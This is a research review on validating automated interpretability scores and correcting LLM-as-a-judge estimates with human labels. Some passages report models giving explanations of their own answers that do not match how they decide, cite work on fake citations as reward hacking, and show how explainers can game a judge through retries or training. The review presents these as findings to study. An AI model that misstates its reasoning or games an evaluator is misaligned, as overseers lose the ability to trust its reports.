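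The ninth-token rule works because Neuronpedia centres each GPT-2 passage on the feature's strongest activation, so the ninth of 17 tokens is nearly always marked in activating passages. The sampler for the other passages restarts from the same random seed every time, so it keeps choosing the same positions, which rarely include the ninth. If the positions were truly random, the rule would score 0.880.

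Neuronpedia stores the scorers' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks. Running the public scoring code on all 2,030 stored runs in the study gave the same marks and reproduced the stored order of the passages. This is strong evidence that the marks are right, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can tell which version of the code produced the runs.

Other pipelines have similar flaws. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. No such rule can work on detection, which shows passages without marks. The data for OpenAI's original simulation test list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, whereas GPT-4's simulations scored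 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this shortcut.

### Shuffled explanations and matched marks

A shortcut rule can beat a scorer that doesn't use the shortcut, so Chen looked at activating passages where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted passages with an unmarked ninth token 24 percentage points less often than others from the same run. It may have relied on position, or these passages may have been harder to judge. Llama 3.1 70B accepted them only 4 points less often, which could be chance. A suspicious number of marks didn't make either model less likely to accept an activating passage.

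Chen removed the shortcut by giving each non-activating passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length, so that the marks no longer revealed the answer. A rule that uses only the marks can't have a balanced accuracy above (1 + T)/2, where T is the largest difference between activating and non-activating passages in the probability of any set of mark patterns. If both groups have the same patterns equally often, T is 0 and every such rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. With matched marks, the count rule fell from 0.969 to 0.499 and the ninth-token rule from 0.979 to 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001, so it apparently relied on the description and the text.

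A more direct test is to give the scorer another feature's description. If the score stays high, it can't be evidence about the original description. Chen used this control in a simulation task with Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The test passages were 64 tokens long, and Chen chose random boundaries for those that activated the feature, so the strongest activation could be anywhere in the passage. Over 49 features, the average correlation between Jev's predictions and the true activations was 0.331 when Jev had the right description and 0.013 when it had another feature's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

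Chen combines the two checks into one standard. A score counts as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items with the real explanation but not with a shuffled one. Jev meets this standard on the new passages, where rules based on position score close to zero. It fails on Neuronpedia's stored passages, where it scores 0.478 and a rule that always predicts activity at the centre token scores about 0.72. But Jev keeps only about 6% of its score there when the description is shuffled, so it was clearly using the description. A scorer that fails to beat a rule may therefore still be using the explanation, but the size of its score is uninformative.

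The shuffled control is also easy to pass. Another feature's description is usually about something completely different, so even a crude scorer would do worse with it. A scorer could pass and still fail to distinguish "2000" from "2000 and 2001". Descriptions that are slightly too broad or too narrow would make a harder control.

#### Are published rankings wrong?

Chen's results concern how high the scores are. They do not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong, because a shortcut that raises every score equally leaves the order unchanged. Jev's scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new passages and 0.51 with the centre-token rule's scores. By a criterion Chen set in advance, these correlations did not show any harm to the ranking.

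The test might have missed real harm, however. When Chen planted a position cue in passages, Jev's scores rose but the order of the features hardly changed. There was no harm for the test to detect, so it is still unknown whether it can detect any.

Chen could rescore only one published comparison, between a large and a small SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Matching the marks changed the gap between the two SAEs by 0.004, much less than the published gap of 0.03. This is weak reassurance, because the rescored gap had the opposite sign from the published one with either set of marks, and both could be due to chance.

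These controls are useful when people reject a description that a scorer passes. If shuffling the descriptions barely changes the score, the disagreement can be set aside because the score didn't depend on the description. If the score drops sharply, the scorer was using the description and the disagreement is real, but the control can't show which judgment is correct. The same check is worth running on human raters, because people doing a fuzzing task could also notice the extra marks and agree with the scorer for a reason unrelated to the explanation.

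### Features of untrained networks

A score can depend on the description and still be poor evidence that a network has learned anything. In Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the test was to apply the whole procedure to networks with random parameters. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

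- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with its parameters replaced by random numbers of similar size, either including or excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

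Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

The control helps explain why random networks do so well. Random parameters still turn the same word into the same activity each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. One feature in an untrained Pythia model responded to "papers", and its description was about papers. That description may be accurate, and the high score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the model learned the concept.

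Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the average scores had hidden. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the tokens, where p is each token's share of the activation. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in trained models, but tended to stay low in random models. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had descriptions that scored well.

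Entropy is a crude measure of how abstract a feature is, because a feature that responds to eight unrelated words has the same entropy as one that responds to eight words for kindness. It is useful only alongside the fuzzing score.

Some descriptions from random networks were also too broad. One begins "Adjectives describing size", but the word "small" activated the feature in all three listed examples. A person or model judge who read only the description would probably think the feature was more sophisticated than it is.

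### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made part of the SAE random. An SAE's encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. The SAE approximates the network's activity as the sum of zⱼdⱼ over all features, plus a constant, where zⱼ is the activation of feature j and dⱼ is its direction.

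The researchers compared a normal SAE with three restricted versions. In one, the decoder's directions were random and never changed. In another, which they call soft-frozen, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed. These are the results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B:

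| SAE | Share of variance reproduced | Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature | Score for editing one fact and leaving others alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o-mini also described 200 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate those features. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and about 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs.

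The conclusion is fair for most of the measures, but the result for descriptions is weaker than it looks. A description's score depends on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder of the soft-frozen SAE was free to learn, so its features didn't have random patterns of activity. The frozen-encoder SAE is a better test of whether random features get high scores, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

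The soft-frozen directions weren't entirely random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of about 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore still learn a lot.

In 30 comparisons across three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than restricted versions at reproducing the network's activity in all 30, at detecting concepts in 21 and at editing facts in 20. The description scores came from a single run, so they were not tested for significance.

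In a separate experiment, the researchers trained four types of SAE on artificial data they had generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

Random controls can resolve a disagreement about what a high score means. Suppose a scorer gives a set of features high marks, but an expert says the features reveal nothing about what the model learned. If features from a random version of the model score just as well, the high marks are not evidence against the expert's view. The controls can't show that a particular description is false. The description about "papers" is accurate, and people would probably approve it too.

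### Repeating the score with different passages

A model's rating may differ from a person's by no more than the model's own ratings differ from each other. van der Ben and colleagues, whose study of different explainers is discussed above, also measured how much a feature's score changes with other choices that should matter little. They used about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a model rates how well ordinary passages match the description, and the score is high if the best matches are also the passages that activate the feature most.

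The table shows the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Values below 0.5 are usually considered poor and values above 0.75 good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
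| The random draw of activating passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| The explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation, detection and purity were fairly robust to paraphrasing, but fuzzing was not. All four scores were unreliable when the researchers drew new activating passages from the same texts. For simulation and purity, a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on another. Low values in the first row are less worrying, because a feature may really behave differently on encyclopedia articles and computer code. But simulation scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text.

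Averaging over several draws would help in some cases. By a standard formula, the average of k scores with reliability r has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Detection would need 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75. No practical number of draws is enough when r is close to zero, as it is for simulation.

The instability makes lists of the "most interpretable" features unreliable. Two random selections of 10 features from 250 would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the overlap between the top tens from two draws was close to or below that level. Average scores did not show this, because features that moved up the list cancelled out those that moved down. The descriptions also stayed similar in meaning when the scores changed, so comparing their text would not have revealed the problem.

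#### Pipeline choices and SAE design

Many papers use such scores to compare SAE designs. Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each of these pipeline choices and how much from the SAE's design. For every score and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more than the design. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

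Scores can still sometimes distinguish between two SAE designs. Random differences between draws affect each feature separately and largely cancel out when scores are averaged over 250 features from each SAE. The largest difference between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation. Its standard error is about 0.09 standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to come from noise in individual features. But the same two designs were almost equal on fuzzing, so the result depends on the choice of score.

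Changing the collection of texts is a more serious problem for comparisons between papers, because it shifts the average score. The mean simulation score for the same SAE on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections. Two papers that used different texts could easily report a difference of 0.1 between identical SAEs. A paper that compares two SAEs on the same texts avoids most of this problem.

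Van der Ben and colleagues recommend rerunning the scoring with new draws before interpreting any difference. They suggest treating scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Their study covers only one scorer and one layer of each model.

Scores can also be stable without being accurate. As Chen points out, a shortcut present in every version of a pipeline adds no variation, so this kind of study can't detect it. The count rule, for example, could give very stable scores without using any descriptions.

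Repeating the score with new passages can show which disagreements are only noise. If a person rates a feature's description highly and a scorer first gives it a low score but then a high one on new passages, the first disagreement needs no deeper explanation. Low reliability also limits how closely any scorer can match people. If errors are independent, the expected correlation between two sets of ratings is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For detection on Pythia, where reliability across draws is 0.18, the scores would correlate with even perfectly reliable human ratings at no more than about 0.42.

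The limit doesn't apply when people and a scorer use the same passages, as in several of the human checks described earlier, because an unusual set of passages affects both in the same way. High agreement in those checks may therefore not hold if different passages are drawn.

### Testing the neuron explanations of 2023

A faithful explanation should make correct predictions about inputs that the explainer never saw. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested this on explanations GPT-4 had written for OpenAI. They chose 300 explanations from the highest-scoring group, the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

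GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that each explanation covered, and the researchers put them into sentences to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them. Neurons responded to 64% of the words that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also to a word in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

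Huang and colleagues use the description "year 2000 and 2001" to show how a false explanation can get a perfect simulation score. The score came from ten passages, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. If the neuron responds only to "2000", the error can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". When a share p of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. If one passage in a thousand contains it, that chance is 0.5%. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would reveal the error.

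Among these 300 explanations, higher simulation scores did not go with better results on the new test (correlation −0.1). The scores were therefore no help in choosing among the best-scoring explanations. They could still be useful over their full range, since all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether GPT-2 XL used the neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, copying in their activity from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran similar swaps on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about the same effect as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the concept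 had a much larger effect.

These results are about individual neurons in an old model, with explanations from the GPT-4 of 2023, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate of current descriptions of SAE features. The methods can still resolve two common kinds of disagreement. If a person thinks a description is too broad and a scorer passes it, examples from the disputed part of its range can show which judgment is right. If they disagree about whether a feature affects what the model does, changing the feature's activity gives better evidence than either opinion. A failed swap is less conclusive than a successful one, since the feature might matter for some other task.

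Some explanations are too vague to test. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", as in "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'". Two raters may disagree about this explanation because one thinks it also covers other negative prefixes, such as "un" and "non". They would have to agree on its meaning before an experiment could show whether it is true.

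### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

The experiment by Mayne and colleagues, cited earlier as evidence about self-knowledge, similarly tested the reasons models give for their own answers. Its details show how much such a test can reveal about a single explanation.

The 18 models answered yes-or-no questions about real records, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and moral dilemmas with two options. Five predictor models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a similar case, usually a real record that differed in one or two characteristics. The study used 7,000 pairs of original and similar cases from seven datasets.

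The measure is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieves. It equals (B − A) / (1 − A), where A is the accuracy without the explanation and B is the accuracy with it. For example, explanations that raise accuracy from 80% to 86% score 0.3, because they remove 30% of the errors. The actual gains were between 4 and 11 percentage points.

An explanation counts as highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rates for ten of the models were:

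| Model | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but among the others, stronger models were not reliably less misleading. All the models are now at least a generation old.

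In a moral dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would hit four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. This shows that the explanation was misleading, because the principle did not determine the model's choices. Most raters who saw only the first answer would probably be satisfied with the explanation, since the principle is coherent and relevant.

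Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of the predictors' errors on average, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset. An average over topics can therefore hide areas where a model's explanations are nearly useless.

#### How much comes from the model's own explanation

Most of the benefit remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This is a much stricter control than a shuffled explanation, because the substitute is relevant and supports the same answer. For the top three models in each of five families, their own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the errors and the substitutes removed 28% to 33%. The advantage of the models' own explanations was statistically significant in every family, but only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

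About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another capable model would also have given. Those reasons could still be faithful, because different models may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. But a large gain in prediction is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears.

Some errors also come from the model rather than its explanation, because a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would remove only 78% of the errors for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The real explanations removed about 35% for both, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the remaining errors. Still, this inconsistency makes one wrong prediction weak evidence against an explanation, and an evaluator would need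 to repeat the questions before rejecting it.

Prediction tests can resolve a disagreement about whether a model follows the rule it states. If a person accepts GPT-5.2's principle and a model judge doubts it, the result on the swapped dilemma supports the judge. These tests can't show whether an explanation is clear or detailed enough for its reader. The predictors in this study were language models, so an explanation that helped them might be less useful to a person. Testing this would require people to make the same predictions.

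## Statistical methods for certifying interpretability results with a model judge

An experiment can show whether one description of a feature is true, but nobody can run careful experiments on millions of descriptions. Instead, researchers can have a model judge rate all of them, then check a few hundred with more reliable methods and use the results to correct for the judge's mistakes. How good the judge must be depends on the claim its ratings are used to support.

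### Three claims and the agreement each needs

An evaluator might want to certify that a particular explanation is good, that a certain share of a set of explanations is good, or that one explainer is better than another.

Certifying a particular explanation requires level agreement on individual items. Two rates describe how well a judge does this. Sensitivity is the share of good explanations that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it fails. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.40. It almost never rejects a good explanation, but it passes 60% of the bad ones. The meaning of a pass then depends on how many explanations were good to begin with:

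| Good explanations in the set | Judge passes | Passed explanations that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 94% |
| 54% | 80% | 66% |
| 20% | 67% | 29% |

When 54% of explanations are good, a third of those the judge passes are bad. Its rejections are more reliable, since 92% of the explanations it fails are bad. For 95% of passed explanations to be good, the judge would have to fail about 94% of bad explanations (a specificity of 0.94).

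Certifying the share of explanations that are good is easier than certifying each one. The judge can be wrong about many explanations, as long as the evaluator knows how often it accepts bad ones and how often it rejects good ones, and corrects for both.

Certifying that explainer A beats explainer B requires a kind of rank agreement, because the judge has to put the two averages in the right order. A judge that is equally lenient with both will get the order right but understate the gap. With the error rates above, a true lead of 10 points appears as only 3.7 points. If the judge is more lenient with one explainer, it can get the order wrong.

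All three claims also depend on who or what decides that an explanation is good. Chehbouni and colleagues list seven kinds of measurement validity, and agreement with human ratings supports only one of them. If the human raters saw only the text, even a perfect correction estimates only the share of explanations that people find plausible. An evaluator could instead test whether each feature in a sample responds to new examples that its description covers, and use the results as the trusted labels. The same formulas would then estimate the share of descriptions that would pass the test.

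### Correcting a pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The judge's pass rate has two parts, the good explanations that it rightly passes and the bad ones that it wrongly passes:

pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

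Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge described above passes 80% of a set of explanations, the share that is actually good is (0.80 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.37, or 54%. In a set of 1,000, about 541 are good, and the judge passes 524 of them. It also passes 276 of the 459 bad ones, for a total of 800.

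The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Because the formula divides by J, a poor judge magnifies any error in the other numbers. Suppose the evaluator measured the judge's error rates on 100 good and 100 bad explanations. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 40% to 69%. If people had instead labelled 200 random explanations and the evaluator had ignored the judge, the interval would have been narrower, at about 47% to 61%.

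Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge is worth using in this way. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where the true rate is 50% and the supply of judge ratings is unlimited. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbot answers, was good enough, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is worth using also depends on the task.

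### Why the correction doesn't transfer to another explainer

Suppose a second explainer has the same true rate but writes longer text, and the judge finds its bad explanations more convincing. The judge's specificity falls to 0.25.

| | First explainer | Second explainer |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 54% | 54% |
| Specificity | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 87% |
| Corrected with the first explainer's error rates | 54% | 73% |
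| Corrected with its own error rates | 54% | 54% |

The two explainers are equal, but the second seems to lead by 7 points before the correction and by 19 points after it. The old correction enlarged this false lead by dividing it by 0.37. Lee and colleagues' main analysis assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled set as on the set under evaluation. They consider this reasonable when the judge and prompt stay the same, and discuss how to relax it when length or style affects the verdicts. The experiments on length and confidence suggest that such effects are common, so an evaluator has to measure the error rates separately for each explainer.

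*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
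|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates measured on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error rates measured on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, labels from each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models turned a small real lead for Gemma into a large, apparently certain deficit. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma, which is too low for any formula to recover much, so the interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, explained below, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

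Testing for a difference in error rates is not a sufficient safeguard. On maths questions, the difference in J between the two models was not significant, and the models were almost equally accurate. The correction based on Qwen's error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses human labels on a random sample of the explanations to correct the judge's average over the whole set. The correction is the average gap between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on that sample. The method does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

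Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 explanations. In a random sample of 100 of them, it passes 84 and people pass 57. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 27 points higher than the human rate, so the estimated human pass rate for the whole set is 80 − 27 = 53%.

A refinement called PPI++ also chooses how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate in the whole set − judge's pass rate in the sample)

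Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, while λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and here it is about 0.57. The estimate is then 57 + 0.57 × (80 − 84), or about 55%. The adjustment lowers the estimate because the judge approved 84% of the sample but only 80% of the whole set, so the sample probably contained slightly too many good explanations by chance.

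*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a formula for how much a judge adds to human labels. With n human labels, N explanations and a correlation of r between the judge and people, adding the judge makes the labels equivalent to n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N)) human labels alone. The judge in the example has an r² of about 0.21, so 100 labels are equivalent to about 124. With an r² of 0.6, they would be equivalent to 217. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge with an r² below 0.2.

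Unlike the error-rate correction, PPI++ is never less precise in large samples than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues still prefer the error-rate correction because prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same population as the set under evaluation. If 75% of the explanations in an old labelled set were good and only 50% of the new ones are, prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer, while the error-rate correction still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

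That condition is unlikely to hold when the explainer changes. Fiedler proves that adapting PPI++ to reuse another model's labels, by assuming equal error rates, turns it into the error-rate formula, with the same division by J. So no statistical method removes the need for new labels. For a new explainer, it is safer to label a random sample of its own explanations and apply PPI++.

#### High agreement does not remove the need for a correction

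Researchers often report that a model judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then analyse its raw scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows how this can fail, using 860 essays by US students on four topics. Trained raters scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models also scored the essays, and their average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters on a random 30 essays per topic, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. But the models' raw scores did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). On a five-point scale, the models rated essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and essays on another 0.06 points too low.

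After correction by prediction-powered inference, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of labels, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance. If the four topics had been four explainers, the uncorrected analysis would have ranked them falsely.

In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random error gives very consistent scores, so even a small bias towards one explainer looks like a real difference. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one simulation with a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of tests still found a difference that didn't exist.

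### How many labels, and on which explanations

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each explainer and treats 15 as the minimum. People should label a random sample, and to compare explainers, they should label every explainer's description of the same features. These label counts are enough for the method to work properly, but not for a precise answer. With 30 labels and a judge that adds little information, the estimate of a true rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

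#### Finding enough bad explanations

A random sample may contain too few bad explanations to measure specificity. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on whether a description was faithful for 102 of 105 responses. It called every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. With only three inaccurate responses, the judge's true specificity could be anywhere from 0% to about 70%.

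*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that its procedure for labeling citations as real or fake was 96% accurate in a first check, but a judge that called every citation real might have done as well. A second check of 150 citations deliberately included more suspected fakes. When the judge overruled a stricter automatic checker and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45. When it called a citation fake, it was right 48 times out of 60. The worst results came from citations that the checker had approved and the judge had never seen, of which only 12 out of 20 had the right label. An interpretability pipeline that sends only some descriptions to a judge could likewise miss errors in the ones it doesn't send.

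For certifying single explanations, showing with 95% confidence that the judge's specificity is at least 0.94 requires testing it on 49 bad explanations if it catches all of them, or 78 if it misses one.

An evaluator can use a second model judge to find informative cases for a person to label. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, had DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judge the same 3,000 responses. A person then labelled all 252 responses on which they disagreed and a sample of 252 on which they agreed. The disagreements made up half of the labelled set but only 8.4% of all responses, so the researchers reweighted the two groups. DeepSeek was too strict and Claude too lenient, a difference that their similar overall accuracy (91.4% and 90.0%) does not show.

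This kind of sampling fails if one group gets too few labels. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) used prediction-powered inference to estimate an improvement in answers to 179 questions. The judge's estimate was 10.0 points and the corrected estimate was 15.5, but the interval ran from −1.9 to +33.0. Experts had labelled only two of the 88 questions on which the judge found no improvement, so each of those two labels had a very large weight.

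Combining judges can also offset their leniency. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that tended to accept invalid outputs. A majority vote had a worst-case error of 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges objected cut this to 2.8%, and a correction based on human labels for outputs from five of the models being judged cut it to 1.2%. The threshold of four may suit only those judges and that task, so a new application would still need its own labels.

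#### One label each, or several?

To estimate a share, labeling more explanations once is better than labeling fewer explanations repeatedly. With a budget of 300 labels, labeling 100 explanations three times each instead of 300 once reduces the noise in the labels, but it increases the sampling error by more. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result for large budgets and choices between two options, under particular assumptions.

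Collecting only one label per explanation changes what the result measures. Suppose each person labels a random 10% of explanations wrongly. The error-rate correction for the judge in the running example would then give 53%, the share that a typical single rater passes, rather than the 54% that are actually good. The difference is small because the errors nearly cancel, but if 90% were good, single raters would pass only 82%. If the standard is a panel's verdict, at least some explanations need several labels. The evaluator also needs these to calculate a human baseline. A sensible compromise is to collect one label for most of the sample and three for a random part of it.

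More labels won't help if an explanation has no single right rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often allow more than one valid interpretation, while the usual way of validating a judge gives each item one correct label. The vague neuron description about the prefix "an", discussed above, is one example. An evaluator could ask raters to mark such cases, then report the result twice, once counting them as good and once as bad.

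### Explanations selected or trained to please the judge

All these corrections rely on a judge's error rates on a particular set of explanations. If an explainer then uses the judge's verdicts to choose or improve its explanations, the set changes and those error rates no longer apply.

Repeated attempts are the simplest case. Suppose the explainer writes a new explanation whenever the judge rejects one, and that its later attempts are no better than its first. A bad explanation has a 60% chance of passing each time. After three attempts, the chance that at least one bad explanation for the same feature has passed is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If the true rate stays at 54% and the judge's verdicts on different attempts are independent, the results are:

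| Attempts allowed | Bad explanations that pass | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with the original error rates | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 84% | 93% | 88% | 54% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 100% | 54% |

After three attempts, the original correction certifies every explanation as good. This simple model assumes that a second attempt never turns a bad explanation into a good one, because it treats each feature as either hard or easy to explain. In practice, rewriting may well improve some explanations, and a judge that rejects one version for a good reason will often reject the next. The pass rate would rise in both cases, and new labels are needed to measure how much of the rise comes from better explanations. Liu and colleagues had researchers rate the final versions of their agent's accounts, which is the right stage for a human check.

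Training an explainer against the judge may be worse than allowing it repeated attempts. An explainer rewarded for each pass can learn which kinds of text the judge accepts, including kinds that were rare or absent in the sample people originally labelled. Longer explanations and explanations that omit qualifications are likely examples. No published experiment seems to measure how fast a judge's specificity falls when an explainer trains against it.

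*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence about selection. In it, models check whether sentence pairs used to test a model's grammar are sound. On the BLiMP benchmark, the models' verdicts matched the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than those of a panel of five people. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the pairs that people reject, compared with 47% for a single person. People rejected only 5.5% of the pairs, so accepting every pair would have given about 94.5% agreement. A set filtered by such a model can therefore look well validated while keeping most of its faulty pairs.

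The remedy is to label a random sample of the final explanations, after all selection and training. If training continues, each new version of the explainer needs new labels. Using a separate judge for certification helps only partly, because judges from different companies share some preferences.

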